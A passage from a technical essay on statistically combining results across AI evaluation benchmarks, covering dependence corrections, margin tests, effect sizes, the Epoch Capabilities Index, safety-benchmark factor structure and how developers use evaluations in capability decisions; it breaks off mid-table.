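The tests were two-sided, so a significant result shows that two models differ in at least one language, but not that one is better in all four. The harmonic mean may also have been unnecessary. The four languages have separate items, so the p-values for each pair of models are probably close to independent, and Fisher's method would often have had more power.

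### Calibrating with joint permutations

Merging doesn't suit an evaluator who wants to detect a change on any one metric. A joint permutation test keeps the separate p-values and uses the raw scores to find out how the combined statistic behaves under the global null. Winkler and colleagues describe the method, which the statistician Fortunato Pesarin developed under the name non-parametric combination. For two models, it works as follows:

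1. Choose the unit that the results share. This is an item if several metrics or benchmarks use the same items, a passage if the questions come in groups, or a training run if the claim is about a training method.
2. Calculate a p-value for each benchmark and combine them into one statistic, such as Fisher's X.
3. For each unit, decide at random whether to swap the two models' results. Make each swap on every metric and benchmark that uses the unit. If the units are training runs, shuffle the labels of whole runs instead.
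4. Recalculate all the p-values and the combined statistic.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 m times, and count the number of times, r, that the statistic is at least as large as the real one. The combined p-value is (r + 1)/(m + 1).

A joint permutation test preserves the dependence by making the same swaps on every benchmark at once. Suppose three metrics are exact copies of one another, each with a p-value of 0.05. The combined p-value should also be 0.05, but Fisher's formula gives 0.006. In the joint permutation test, the three p-values are equal in every shuffle, so the combined statistic reaches its observed value only when the shared p-value is 0.05 or less. The test therefore gives a combined p-value of about 0.05.

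The test is valid only if the units are independent of one another and the two models' results on each unit are exchangeable under the global null. Exchangeable here means that swapping the models' complete sets of results on a unit would not change the joint distribution of the data. The benchmarks do not have to be exchangeable with each other, so one can record passes and another minutes.

The p-values in steps 2 and 4 can come from an ordinary formula even if its assumptions fail, because the shuffles determine the final p-value. Winkler and colleagues call these intermediate numbers "u-values" to avoid confusion with valid p-values. They add that joint permutation makes corrections such as Brown's unnecessary.

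A permutation test needs enough units to shuffle. The comparison of QK-Norm with a baseline had six training runs as its units, three of each kind. There are only 20 ways to label three of the six runs as QK-Norm, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05, however many tasks the suite contains. The published p-value of 0.0037 from Stouffer's method therefore relied heavily on that method's assumptions. Five runs of each kind would allow 252 labellings and a p-value as low as 0.004.

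Joint permutation cannot help if one judge scored everything, because there is no second judge to swap with. It is also harder to use when the evaluator is testing one model against a fixed limit. The evaluator can randomly flip the signs of the differences from the limit, but this requires the differences to be distributed symmetrically around zero under the null, which is not the case for pass/fail scores tested against a limit of 60%.

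### Correcting for an estimated correlation

When joint permutation is impossible, the evaluator can estimate the correlations between the benchmarks' z-scores and adjust the formulas. If the benchmarks are dependent only because they share items, the evaluator can calculate the correlation directly from the overlap. Otherwise, the evaluator can resample the shared units with replacement many times, recalculate every benchmark's z-score each time, and use the correlations between the recalculated z-scores as the estimates. *Identifying the Potential Mechanism of Action of SNPs Associated With Breast Cancer* describes this procedure for genetic tests on the same patients, though it uses a faster formula for its own results.

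Past data can also help estimate the correlations. *Stouffer's Test in a Large Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing* uses genes that show no sign of a difference. An AI developer could similarly use repeated training runs of an unchanged model, since their scores differ only by chance.

The correction to Stouffer's method divides the sum of the z-scores by its true standard deviation. For k benchmarks with an average correlation of r, the formula is

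Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √(k + k(k − 1)r)

For 12 benchmarks with a correlation of 0.3, the divisor in Stouffer's method rises from 3.5 to 7.2, so the z-scores have to average 0.98 instead of 0.47 for the combined result to be significant at the 0.05 level. The average of these 12 z-scores varies as much as the average of 12/4.3, or about 2.8, independent ones.

Brown's method corrects Fisher's. Because dependence changes the variance of Fisher's statistic X but not its mean, Brown approximates X by a chi-squared variable with f degrees of freedom multiplied by a constant c. Such a variable has a mean of cf and a variance of 2c²f. Setting these equal to the mean and variance of X gives two equations:

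cf = 2k

2c²f = Var(X)

Their solution is c = Var(X)/(4k) and f = 8k²/Var(X). The evaluator then compares X/c with a chi-squared distribution with f degrees of freedom.

To find Var(X), the evaluator needs the covariance between each pair of terms in X. Brown calculated it by numerical integration and also gave a simple approximation. Kost and McDermott published a more accurate one in 2002. For one-sided tests with normal statistics, it is

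covariance ≈ 3.263r + 0.710r² + 0.027r³

At r = 1 this equals 4, the variance of a single term. For 12 benchmarks with r = 0.3, the variance of X is about 186, as before, so c = 3.9 and f = 6.2. Since an independent p-value contributes 2 degrees of freedom, the 12 benchmarks again count as about three independent ones. X must reach about 50 to be significant at the 0.05 level, compared with 36.4 under independence. *Combining p-values from various statistical methods for microbiome data* writes the degrees of freedom as 2f, so its f is the equivalent number of independent tests.

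For the earlier suite with p-values of 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.30, a correlation of 0.3 raises Stouffer's combined p-value from 0.003 to 0.023 and Fisher's from 0.0076 to about 0.028. An evaluator without a reliable estimate of the correlation can instead report how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. For this suite, Stouffer's p-value stays below 0.05 unless the average correlation exceeds 0.60.

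In the genetic simulations by Cinar and Viechtbauer, the two-sided version of Brown's method had an average false alarm rate of about 5%, and its rate varied less from gene to gene than that of any other method. The one-sided version did worse because the p-values being combined were two-sided. The corrected Stouffer method had a slightly high false alarm rate. Cinar and Viechtbauer also tested a simulation method that needs only the correlations, not the raw data. It draws sets of correlated normal z-scores, converts them to p-values and combines each set, which gives a null distribution for any combination rule. This worked well with Fisher's and Stouffer's methods, although it became conservative for genes with many tests.

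Other corrections estimate an "effective number of tests" from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the total variation lies in each of several uncorrelated directions. These corrections did not bring the false alarm rates of Fisher's or Stouffer's method close enough to 5%, perhaps because they overestimate the effective number. In the example of 12 benchmarks, three of the formulas that Cinar and Viechtbauer tested give values between 9 and 11 instead of 3. Using 9 would lower the false alarm rate of Stouffer's method only from 21% to 18%. Geneticists mainly used such numbers to adjust the Bonferroni rule, which depends on the smallest p-value and is much less sensitive to moderate correlation than the sums in Fisher's and Stouffer's methods.

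### Rules for unknown dependence

Some combination rules remain valid even when the evaluator has only the published p-values and cannot estimate their correlations well. The table applies several of these rules to the two earlier suites, with Fisher's method for comparison. An exact guarantee means that the false alarm rate never exceeds the stated level, however the p-values depend on each other.

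| Rule | Guarantee under unknown dependence | Evidence spread out (0.10, 0.05, 0.02, 0.30) | One strong result (0.001, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | None | 0.0076 | 0.011 |
| Harmonic mean, uncorrected | Approximate | 0.048 | 0.004 |
| Cauchy combination | Approximate | 0.049 | 0.004 |
| Bonferroni | Exact | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| Harmonic mean × 2.32 | Exact | 0.11 | 0.009 |
| Twice the mean | Exact | 0.24 | 0.60 |
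| Averaged e-values | Exact | 0.48 | 0.22 |

For the first suite, allowing for any dependence raises the p-value at least tenfold compared with Fisher's method, and none of the exact rules rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. For the second suite, the Bonferroni rule does not raise the p-value, because nearly all the evidence is in the smallest p-value.

The Bonferroni rule is only slightly conservative when correlations are moderate. *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments under Joint Normality and Exchangeability* (2026) shows how to calculate a less strict threshold when the test statistics are normal and share a common correlation. For 12 one-sided tests with a correlation of 0.3, this raises the threshold for the smallest p-value only from 0.0042 to 0.0049.

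Unlike the Bonferroni rule, the mean uses every p-value, but it is not itself a valid p-value. Suppose two p-values are equal whenever the first is above 0.10, and otherwise add up to 0.10. Each is uniformly distributed, but their mean is 0.05 whenever the first is 0.10 or less. This happens 10% of the time, so rejecting at 0.05 would double the intended false alarm rate. Ludger Rüschendorf proved that twice the mean is always a valid p-value. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) extends this result to other kinds of average. For example, multiplying the geometric mean by e (about 2.72) gives a valid p-value.

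Twice the mean works best when all the p-values are small and similar. Ten p-values of 0.02 give 0.04, compared with 0.20 from the Bonferroni rule. But a single large p-value can make the combined p-value too large to be useful, as in the second suite. Twice the median is less sensitive to a single large value. With four p-values, the evaluator can double the second smallest, which gives 0.10 for the first suite.

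### Cauchy and harmonic mean combinations

The Cauchy combination test, which Yaowu Liu and Jun Xie published in 2020, converts each p-value to a value on the Cauchy distribution and takes the average:

T = (1/k) × Σ tan((0.5 − pᵢ)π)

combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

For the first suite, the four values are 3.1, 6.3, 15.9 and 0.7. Their average is 6.5, which gives a combined p-value of 0.049.

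The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that averaging does not make extreme values rarer. The average of independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as any one of them, so the test is exact for independent p-values. It is also exact if all the p-values are identical, because the average then equals each value. Between these extremes, the test is an approximation that improves as the significance level approaches zero.

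Two papers from 2025 extend this theory to p-values that tend to be extremely small together. Chakraborty, Guo and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Universal Calibration of Heavy-tailed Combination Tests* that, under a broad class of dependence structures, the false alarm rate of the harmonic mean approaches the stated level as that level approaches zero. In the same limit, the Cauchy test's rate does not exceed the stated level and is often lower. They suggest removing this conservatism by using only the positive half of the Cauchy distribution. This also prevents a p-value of 1 from cancelling all the other evidence, as it does in the ordinary test, which converts it to minus infinity.

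*Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (Gui, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares such tests with the Bonferroni rule. As the significance level approaches zero, the heavy-tailed tests have more power than Bonferroni only if the p-values remain dependent near zero and the real effects are not confined to very few tests. Normal test statistics meet the first condition only if they are perfectly correlated. Most benchmark z-scores are approximately normal, so the heavy-tailed tests should offer little advantage over Bonferroni at strict significance levels. In the second suite, all three rules give 0.004, which is consistent with this.

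The Cauchy test has an advantage in the first suite, with a p-value of 0.049 against 0.08. But the theory does not guarantee its false alarm rate at a level of about 0.05, so an evaluator who wants to use the test at this level should first simulate that rate under plausible correlations.

P-values from overlapping suites can remain dependent near zero. Gui and colleagues give the example of overlapping sets of genes. The same is true of two suites of 12 benchmarks that share six, if the evaluator has already combined the p-values within each suite with a rule such as Cauchy's and the benchmarks' z-scores are jointly normal. If one suite's p-value is below some threshold, the probability that the other's is too approaches one-half as the threshold approaches zero.

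### The dispute over the harmonic mean

Wilson (2019), in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, wrote that the harmonic mean "can be directly interpreted, because it is approximately well calibrated when small", and gave a correction for larger values. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values*, proved that the uncorrected harmonic mean rejects too often at every significance level, even when the p-values are independent. The correction it needs grows without limit as the number of p-values increases. They recommended the Cauchy test or Simes's method instead. Simes's method multiplies the smallest p-value by k, the next smallest by k/2, and so on, then takes the smallest result. It is valid under independence and some forms of positive dependence. For the first suite it gives 0.08, the same as Bonferroni.

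These findings are compatible with the proof by Chakraborty and colleagues, which concerns the limit for a fixed number of tests. With four independent p-values, rejecting when the harmonic mean is 0.05 or less has a false alarm rate of about 5.9%. At a level of 0.001, the rate is too high by only about 0.6% of that level. The uncorrected harmonic mean is a reasonable approximation for a small suite at a strict level, but not for a borderline result. For example, the first suite's harmonic mean is 0.048, which is below 0.05, but the corresponding p-value under independence is about 0.056.

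The larger disagreement is about how much dependence to allow for. Wilson's *Generalized mean p-values for combining dependent tests* (2020) calculates thresholds that formally assume independence but are somewhat robust to dependence. Vovk and Wang instead allow for the worst possible dependence. With four p-values, they multiply the harmonic mean by 2.32, because in the worst case the uncorrected version rejects a true global null 11.6% of the time at the 0.05 level. Benchmarks are unlikely to have this kind of dependence, so the correction is probably too strict for most suites. It is still the safer choice when an error would be serious and the dependence between the p-values is unknown.

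### Averaging e-values

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null. By Markov's inequality, the probability that an e-value reaches 20 under the null is at most 5%, so an evaluator can reject the null at the 0.05 level when the e-value is at least 20. More generally, 1 divided by the e-value, capped at 1, is a valid p-value.

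The average of several e-values is also an e-value, however dependent they are, because its expected value is still at most 1. *E-values as unnormalized weights in multiple testing* (2022) uses the same fact for weighted averages. According to *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023), dividing 1 by the average is the best way to turn several e-values into a p-value, among rules that treat them all alike and do not use randomness.

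Likelihood ratios are a common type of e-value. In the earlier example with 10 losses among 12 flips, suppose the evaluator chose in advance to compare a loss probability of 75% with one of 50%. The observed flips are 14.4 times as likely at 75% as at 50%, so the e-value is 14.4. This corresponds to a p-value of 0.069, while the exact McNemar test gives 0.019.

An evaluator who has only p-values can convert them to e-values with a formula such as 1/(2√p), but this loses more evidence. The p-value of 0.019 becomes an e-value of only 3.6. In the first suite, the e-values are 1.6, 2.2, 3.5 and 0.9, which average 2.1 and give the combined p-value of 0.48 in the table. E-values are therefore a poor choice for a suite of weak results, though they can work well if every benchmark produces strong evidence.

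### Exchangeable p-values

P-values are exchangeable if changing their order would not change their joint distribution. This is often true of repeated tests on random splits of one data set, but less often of different benchmarks. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that, even for exchangeable p-values, a rule that multiplies their mean by a constant needs a constant of at least 2 if it ignores their order. Rules that use the order can give a smaller combined p-value. One calculates the mean of the first p-value, the first two, the first three and so on, then doubles the smallest of these means.

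*Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion* (2026) applies such improvements to the mean and the geometric mean, but finds they do not help the Bonferroni rule. For repeated splits, *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) instead estimates the distribution of the average p-value by repeating the analysis on smaller subsamples, which avoids the fixed multiplier but requires the raw data.

An evaluator can make any set of p-values exchangeable by putting them in random order, but the result then depends on the shuffle. For the first suite, the rule gives 0.04 if 0.02 comes first and 0.24 if the p-values run from largest to smallest. Anyone who could reshuffle in private could soon get a significant result, so random ordering is hard to defend when other people have to trust the decision.

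### Using different rules within one suite

Often only some of the p-values in a suite are dependent, and the evaluator needs a strict rule only for those. A merged p-value with an exact guarantee is itself a valid p-value, so the evaluator can combine it with others, as Vovk and Wang note. Suppose the p-values of 0.10 and 0.05 in the first suite come from two metrics on the same answers, while the other two benchmarks are independent of them and of each other. The Bonferroni rule merges these two dependent p-values into 0.10. Fisher's method then combines 0.10, 0.02 and 0.30 into 0.022, whereas applying the Bonferroni rule to all four original p-values gives 0.08.

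## Large samples, small differences and common scales

Even when the evaluator has handled dependence correctly, a decline too small to matter becomes highly significant if the suite has enough items. Evaluators can instead test against a margin or estimate differences on a common scale, but both require judging how different metrics compare.

### How the amount of data changes the result

When two models answer the same N items, the expected z-score of the McNemar test is approximately

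z = δ × √(N/f)

where δ is the true decline in accuracy and f is the share of items that flip. Suppose the true decline is 0.2 percentage points and 8% of items flip. On 25,000 items, about the size of the suite that Kübler and colleagues used, the expected z-score is 1.1, and a test at the 0.05 level detects the decline about 30% of the time. On 400,000 items, the expected z-score is 4.5 and the test almost always detects it. The model is equally good in both cases. A decline of 0.8 points, four times as large, would also give 4.5 on 25,000 items.

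The expected z-score also depends on the flip rate. If only 2% of items flipped, it would be 2.2 for the same 0.2-point decline on 25,000 items.

A difference in percentage points depends on how many items never flip. Removing those items leaves the z-score unchanged but makes the difference larger. If Kübler and colleagues had kept every flip when they cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 items to 6,807, a 1-point decline on the full benchmark would have become 1.8 points on the shorter one. An evaluator who calls a decline negligible therefore has to say which items it was measured on.

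### A test that rejected every agent

In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models can stand in for people in psychology and economics experiments. They rebuilt 12 published studies, on subjects such as anchoring and bargaining, and ran ten models through them. They gave each model four kinds of prompt, ranging from no assigned role to a full life story, and called each pairing of a model and a prompt an agent.

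Liu and colleagues first tried a combined significance test. For each statistical test in a study, they divided the difference between the agent's and the human effect sizes by its standard error to get a z-score. They summed the squared z-scores within each finding to get a p-value, then used Stouffer's method to combine the findings within each study and then the 12 studies. Every agent had a combined p-value below 0.001, so the test could not show which agents behaved most like people, and they rejected it as a benchmark score.

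They attribute the rejections to the large total sample, which makes even small systematic deviations significant. But their other results suggest that the deviations were not small. The best agent scored 0.265 on their measure of agreement between human and agent effect sizes, while they estimate that a perfect replication would score about 0.93 after allowing for sampling noise. Rejecting every agent was therefore probably correct, but the test fails as a score because it doesn't distinguish agents that are slightly wrong from those that are badly wrong.

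Liu and colleagues replaced the test with two scores, one for agreement on whether each effect exists and one for agreement on its size. Both scores weight every study equally. Meta-analysts usually give precise studies more weight, but Liu and colleagues argue that this assumes all the studies estimate one shared quantity, whereas the studies in their benchmark are separate tasks. They add that, under precision weighting, one large study could hide failures on smaller but equally important ones, and a developer could change an agent's score by paying for more simulated participants.

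These are good reasons not to use precision weights in a ranking, which should reflect how well each agent does on the tasks that matter. They don't show that the weights are wrong in a test of whether chance could explain the results, where they help detect a shared difference. An evaluator can reasonably use precision weights for the test and equal weights for a ranking of the same agents.

Equal weights do not make a ranking independent of sample size either. The first of the two scores depends on the number of participants because it uses Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are with and without an effect. In one example with 320 participants, the human data strongly support an effect, but the agent's F statistic is only 1.2. The formula gives an agreement of about 0.13 (Liu and colleagues report 0.20). With ten times as many simulated participants and the same effect size,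 F would be about 12 and the agreement roughly 0.9. Liu and colleagues prevent this by giving each agent the same number of participants as the original study.

### Testing against a margin

An evaluator who wants to ignore trivial differences can build that into the null hypothesis. The margin, M, is the largest difference that the decision-maker is willing to ignore. If d is the observed decline on a benchmark and s is its standard error, there are two one-sided tests:

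to show that the decline is larger than the margin: z = (d − M)/s

to show that the decline is smaller than the margin: z = (M − d)/s

The right test depends on who carries the burden of proof. When two models answer the same N items, with b losses and c gains, the observed decline d is (b − c)/N and its standard error s is √(b + c − (b − c)²/N)/N. The exact McNemar test does not work here because its null hypothesis is that losses and gains are equally likely, and losses are more likely when the true decline equals the margin.

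Testing for a decline larger than a set margin prevents extra data from making a trivial decline significant. If the true decline is 0.2 points, the margin is 0.5 points and 8% of items flip between correct and incorrect, the expected z-score for a decline larger than the margin is −1.7 on 25,000 items and −6.7 on 400,000.

The table applies a margin of 1 percentage point to the 8-bit cache variant of Llama-3.1 8B, using the published losses and gains. The last column gives the 95% upper bound on the decline, d + 1.645s, which is the smallest margin the variant could meet on each benchmark at the 0.05 level.

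| Benchmark | Decline, points | Standard error | p-value, any decline | p-value, decline over 1 point | Upper bound, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| GPQA | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| IFEval | 0.00 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 2.06 |
| MATH | 2.02 | 0.56 | 0.00019 | 0.035 | 2.95 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.0020 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| MuSR | −0.53 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

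The one-point margin raises Fisher's combined p-value from 0.00044 to 0.81. The variant is almost certainly less accurate than the original, but there is no convincing evidence that it lost more than a point on any benchmark. Even the MATH p-value of 0.035 rises to 0.21 after a Bonferroni correction for six benchmarks.

Fisher's and Stouffer's methods are poor at finding one damaged benchmark when there is a margin. If a model's true decline is well inside the margin, its p-value tends to be close to 1 rather than spread evenly between 0 and 1. Five such benchmarks can mask strong evidence from a sixth, which does not happen with the Bonferroni rule.

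The evaluator needs the all-must-pass test to show that the decline is within the margin on every benchmark. The largest upper bound in the table is 2.95 points, so the variant passes with a margin of 3 points. With a margin of 2 points, it would fail on both MATH and IFEval. Its losses and gains on IFEval are equal, but 541 items are too few to rule out a 2-point decline.

To pass a test with a margin, a model needs the upper bound on its accuracy loss, not just the observed loss, to fall below the margin. Kübler and colleagues cite earlier work that treats accuracy changes of up to 2 points as negligible. A 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B lost 1.73 points over the whole suite, which is under that cutoff, but its upper bound is 2.09, so it would fail a test with a 2-point margin. The 70B model with an 8-bit cache lost 0.29 points, with an upper bound of 0.52. A developer who can tolerate a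 loss of 1 point could accept that variant even if the decline is real, since a cheaper model may be worth a small loss of accuracy.

### Margins on different metrics

Choosing a margin is harder when the benchmarks have different units. In the three-benchmark suite from the first section, the model beat its reference values by 4 percentage points, 0.03 judge points and 3 minutes. Stouffer's method without margins gave a combined p-value of 0.003.

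If the evaluator tests for improvements larger than 1 percentage point, 0.02 judge points and 1 minute, the combined p-value rises to 0.055. If the judge's margin is 0.1 instead and the other two stay the same, the combined p-value rises to 0.89. Both judge margins are tiny on a scale from 1 to 10, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

Choosing these margins means deciding what change in a judge's score matters as much as a change of one percentage point or one minute. Converting scores to p-values doesn't avoid this decision. Testing without margins is the same as setting them all to zero, which means treating any improvement as worth detecting, no matter how small.

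### Standardised effect sizes

Instead of testing, an evaluator can estimate how large the differences are on a common scale. The three main approaches make different assumptions.

| Approach | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis of standardised effects | A standard deviation is worth the same on every benchmark | An average difference with an interval |
| Hierarchical model | The true differences come from one distribution | An estimate for each benchmark, plus their average and spread |
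| Item response theory | One or a few abilities explain the scores | An ability for each model and a difficulty for each item |

A standardised effect size is a difference divided by the standard deviation of the item scores. In the three-benchmark suite, the effect size is 0.08 for programming, 0.02 for the judge's scores and 0.19 for completion time. The programming effect is about five times as large as the judge effect, although the two have equal p-values.

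The evaluator has to use one formula throughout. Liu and colleagues convert many kinds of test statistic to standardised effects, and for a pass rate they double the difference before dividing. Their formula would give 0.16 for the programming result instead of 0.08.

Meta-analysis then averages the effects. The fixed-effect version described earlier assumes one common effect and weights each estimate by 1/s². It gives 0.02, because the judge benchmark has nearly all the items. A random-effects analysis assumes that the true effects vary and adds an estimate of that variation to each squared standard error, which makes the weights more equal. It gives 0.04, although three benchmarks are far too few to estimate the variation well. A plain average is 0.10. All three calculations are correct, so the evaluator has to choose which average suits the decision.

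Standardising can also make equal losses look unequal. When two models answer the same items, each marked right or wrong, the standard deviation of the per-item difference in score is about √f, where f is the fraction of items that only one model gets right. A decline of 0.2 percentage points is therefore 0.007 standard deviations if f is 8%, but 0.014 if f is 2%. An evaluator who cares about the number of wrong answers would not want to count the second decline as twice as bad.

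### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates the difference on every benchmark together with the distribution that those differences come from. It moves each estimate towards the average, and noisy estimates move furthest. With a normal distribution of mean μ and standard deviation τ, the estimate for a benchmark is

(d/s² + μ/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²)

For the 8-bit cache, a simple version that estimates μ and τ from the six results in the table gives an average decline of 0.55 points and a standard deviation between benchmarks of 0.52. The estimated decline on MATH falls from 2.0 points to 1.2. The estimate for IFEval changes from no decline to a decline of 0.5 points, and the estimate for MuSR changes from a gain of 0.5 to a decline of 0.2.

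These estimates are sensible if the six benchmarks are similar enough that a decline on one makes a decline on another more likely. But if the compression damages only mathematical reasoning, they understate the damage on MATH and show losses elsewhere that did not happen. Six benchmarks are too few to tell which is true. If the differences are in incompatible units, the evaluator must also standardise them first, which brings back the problems of the previous method.

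### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory estimates test-takers' abilities and the difficulty of test items from one table of results. Its developers wanted to compare students who had taken different exams. In the common two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − D)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, D is the item's difficulty and a is its slope, also called discrimination. The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and a steeper slope means that it changes faster around that point.

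The research organisation Epoch AI applies this formula to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which developed from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The index replaces the probability of a correct answer with the expected score on a benchmark. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an index score of 150 should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

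The current version is a Bayesian model that estimates abilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives each AI model a 90% credible interval. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this improves the uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The index includes an AI model only if at least four of its normalised scores are between 0.1 and 0.9. Two models fix the scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

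The index largely avoids the problem of sample size because it estimates each benchmark's noise from how far scores fall from the formula's predictions, not from the number of items. This makes it useful for comparing models that differ widely, but not for detecting small declines. Near the middle of the curve, a loss of 0.8 percentage points corresponds to about 0.4 index points on WeirdML and 0.15 on ARC-AGI. The index also doesn't account for which items changed between right and wrong, so it lacks the precision of a paired test. It requires results from many other models on the same benchmarks, which an evaluator with a private suite may not have.

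The statistical model cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects to the effect of this step. By a rough calculation, the formula predicts a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI for an AI model with an index of about 178, and 99% for one with an index of about 167. Changing a perfect score to 99% instead of 99.9% could therefore lower the index it implies by about 11 points, although the model's other results would reduce the effect on its overall index.

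Index scores are also relative. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale has no maximum and is not linear in benchmark accuracy. A high score does not mean a model is good enough for a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest index scores, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee.

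A single ability score can hide differences between kinds of task. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single ability with four and adds human scores. The four-ability model predicted held-out scores much better than a single-ability model did. However, only 6% of the results table was filled, and repeated runs gave inconsistent results for the four abilities until the modellers added assumptions, such as that new releases usually improve on old ones.

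### Eight safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks are even harder to summarise with one number. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each language model eight ability scores. They then used factor analysis on the 134 language models with complete data to see how many underlying abilities could explain those scores.

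A one-factor model explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly, while a three-factor model explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the first of the three factors "refusal strictness". Models that did well on HarmBench, which tests whether they refuse harmful requests, also did well on the similar SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89. But they tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to the second factor, truthfulness, but had a correlation of 0.65 with the third, contextual harm.

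It is less certain that there are three factors than that there is more than one. Another version of the same selection method chose two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot clearly choose between two and three from their data. They also caution that the factors' names only summarise which benchmarks go together.

Averaging the eight scores would count refusal several times and reward a model for refusing more requests of every kind. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that any combined score involves a choice about how to value different outcomes, and recommend reporting distinct abilities separately.

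Combining p-values involves the same choice. Suppose a change makes a model refuse more often, and its z-scores for improvement are 2 on each of three benchmarks that reward refusal and −2 on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises it. If the chance errors are independent, Stouffer's method with equal weights gives a combined p-value of 0.023, which looks like evidence that the model has become safer. If the suite had only one of the three benchmarks that reward refusal, the two z-scores would cancel and the p-value would be 0.5. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the apparent improvement comes from including more benchmarks that reward refusal than penalise it.

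## Using a combined test in a capability or safety decision

A limited search of system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 found no decision that rested on a combined p-value. The search did not cover other developers or the two companies' safety frameworks, so some developers may use one. OpenAI and Anthropic compare individual results with thresholds or earlier models, then make an overall judgement. A combined test could still support part of such a decision if the developer plans it in advance and doesn't overinterpret the result.

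### How developers decide now

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four evaluations for what OpenAI calls High capability in biology, meaning that the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of these questions, it also calculates each score counting refusals as correct.

| Evaluation | Items | Threshold | Score | Score counting refusals as correct |
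|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the four adjusted scores are above their thresholds, so OpenAI took the precaution of treating Astra as High capability. Four other evaluations test for Critical capability, such as helping an expert develop a novel threat. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical in biology.

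The four Critical evaluations use a rank correlation, a share of variance explained, a composite score and a prediction error. Counting how many thresholds are crossed works despite these different units and needs no p-values, but it doesn't show whether a score is on one side of its threshold by luck. A p-value would have the weakness of treating each threshold as exact. OpenAI says that three of these thresholds were difficult to set, and it chose them partly by surveying 14 experts.

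For the High evaluations, a combined test would have added little. Astra's adjusted virology score is more than 12 standard errors above its threshold, so Fisher's method would reject the global null regardless of the other results. How refusals are scored matters more. On the tacit knowledge questions, the score of 90.0% is 54 of 60, for an exact p-value of 0.031 against the 80% threshold. Counting refusals as wrong lowers the score to 38 of 60 and raises the p-value above 0.99, and only two of the four scores then exceed their thresholds.

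OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) cites both benchmarks and expert-led trials, in which the model built working attacks on a browser and an operating system. One such demonstration can establish that a model has a capability. Kaur calculates that if a procedure rarely produces false positives, a reproducible harmful output is strong evidence of capability, but failing to find one may be almost no evidence against it.

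Anthropic often compares a new model with one whose risk it has already assessed. In July 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low alignment risk. In September, Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating to low because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. For the decision about novel chemical and biological weapons, MCNAIR finds that Anthropic relied mostly on red-teaming, in which experts and non-experts tried to get useful help from the model.

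Outsiders usually can't run a combined test on published results. Kaur examined nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the nine described how the results depended on one another.

A combined test seems better suited to routine comparisons between a new model and its predecessor. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra was "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations, and that a decline on one set of image tests was not statistically significant. A combined test planned in advance could show how strong the evidence is for such a claim.

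### Fixing the plan in advance

Suppose a developer wants to know whether compressing a model has made it less accurate. The table shows a plan the developer could write before running either version.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Suite | Ten named benchmarks, with fixed items, prompts and numbers of runs |
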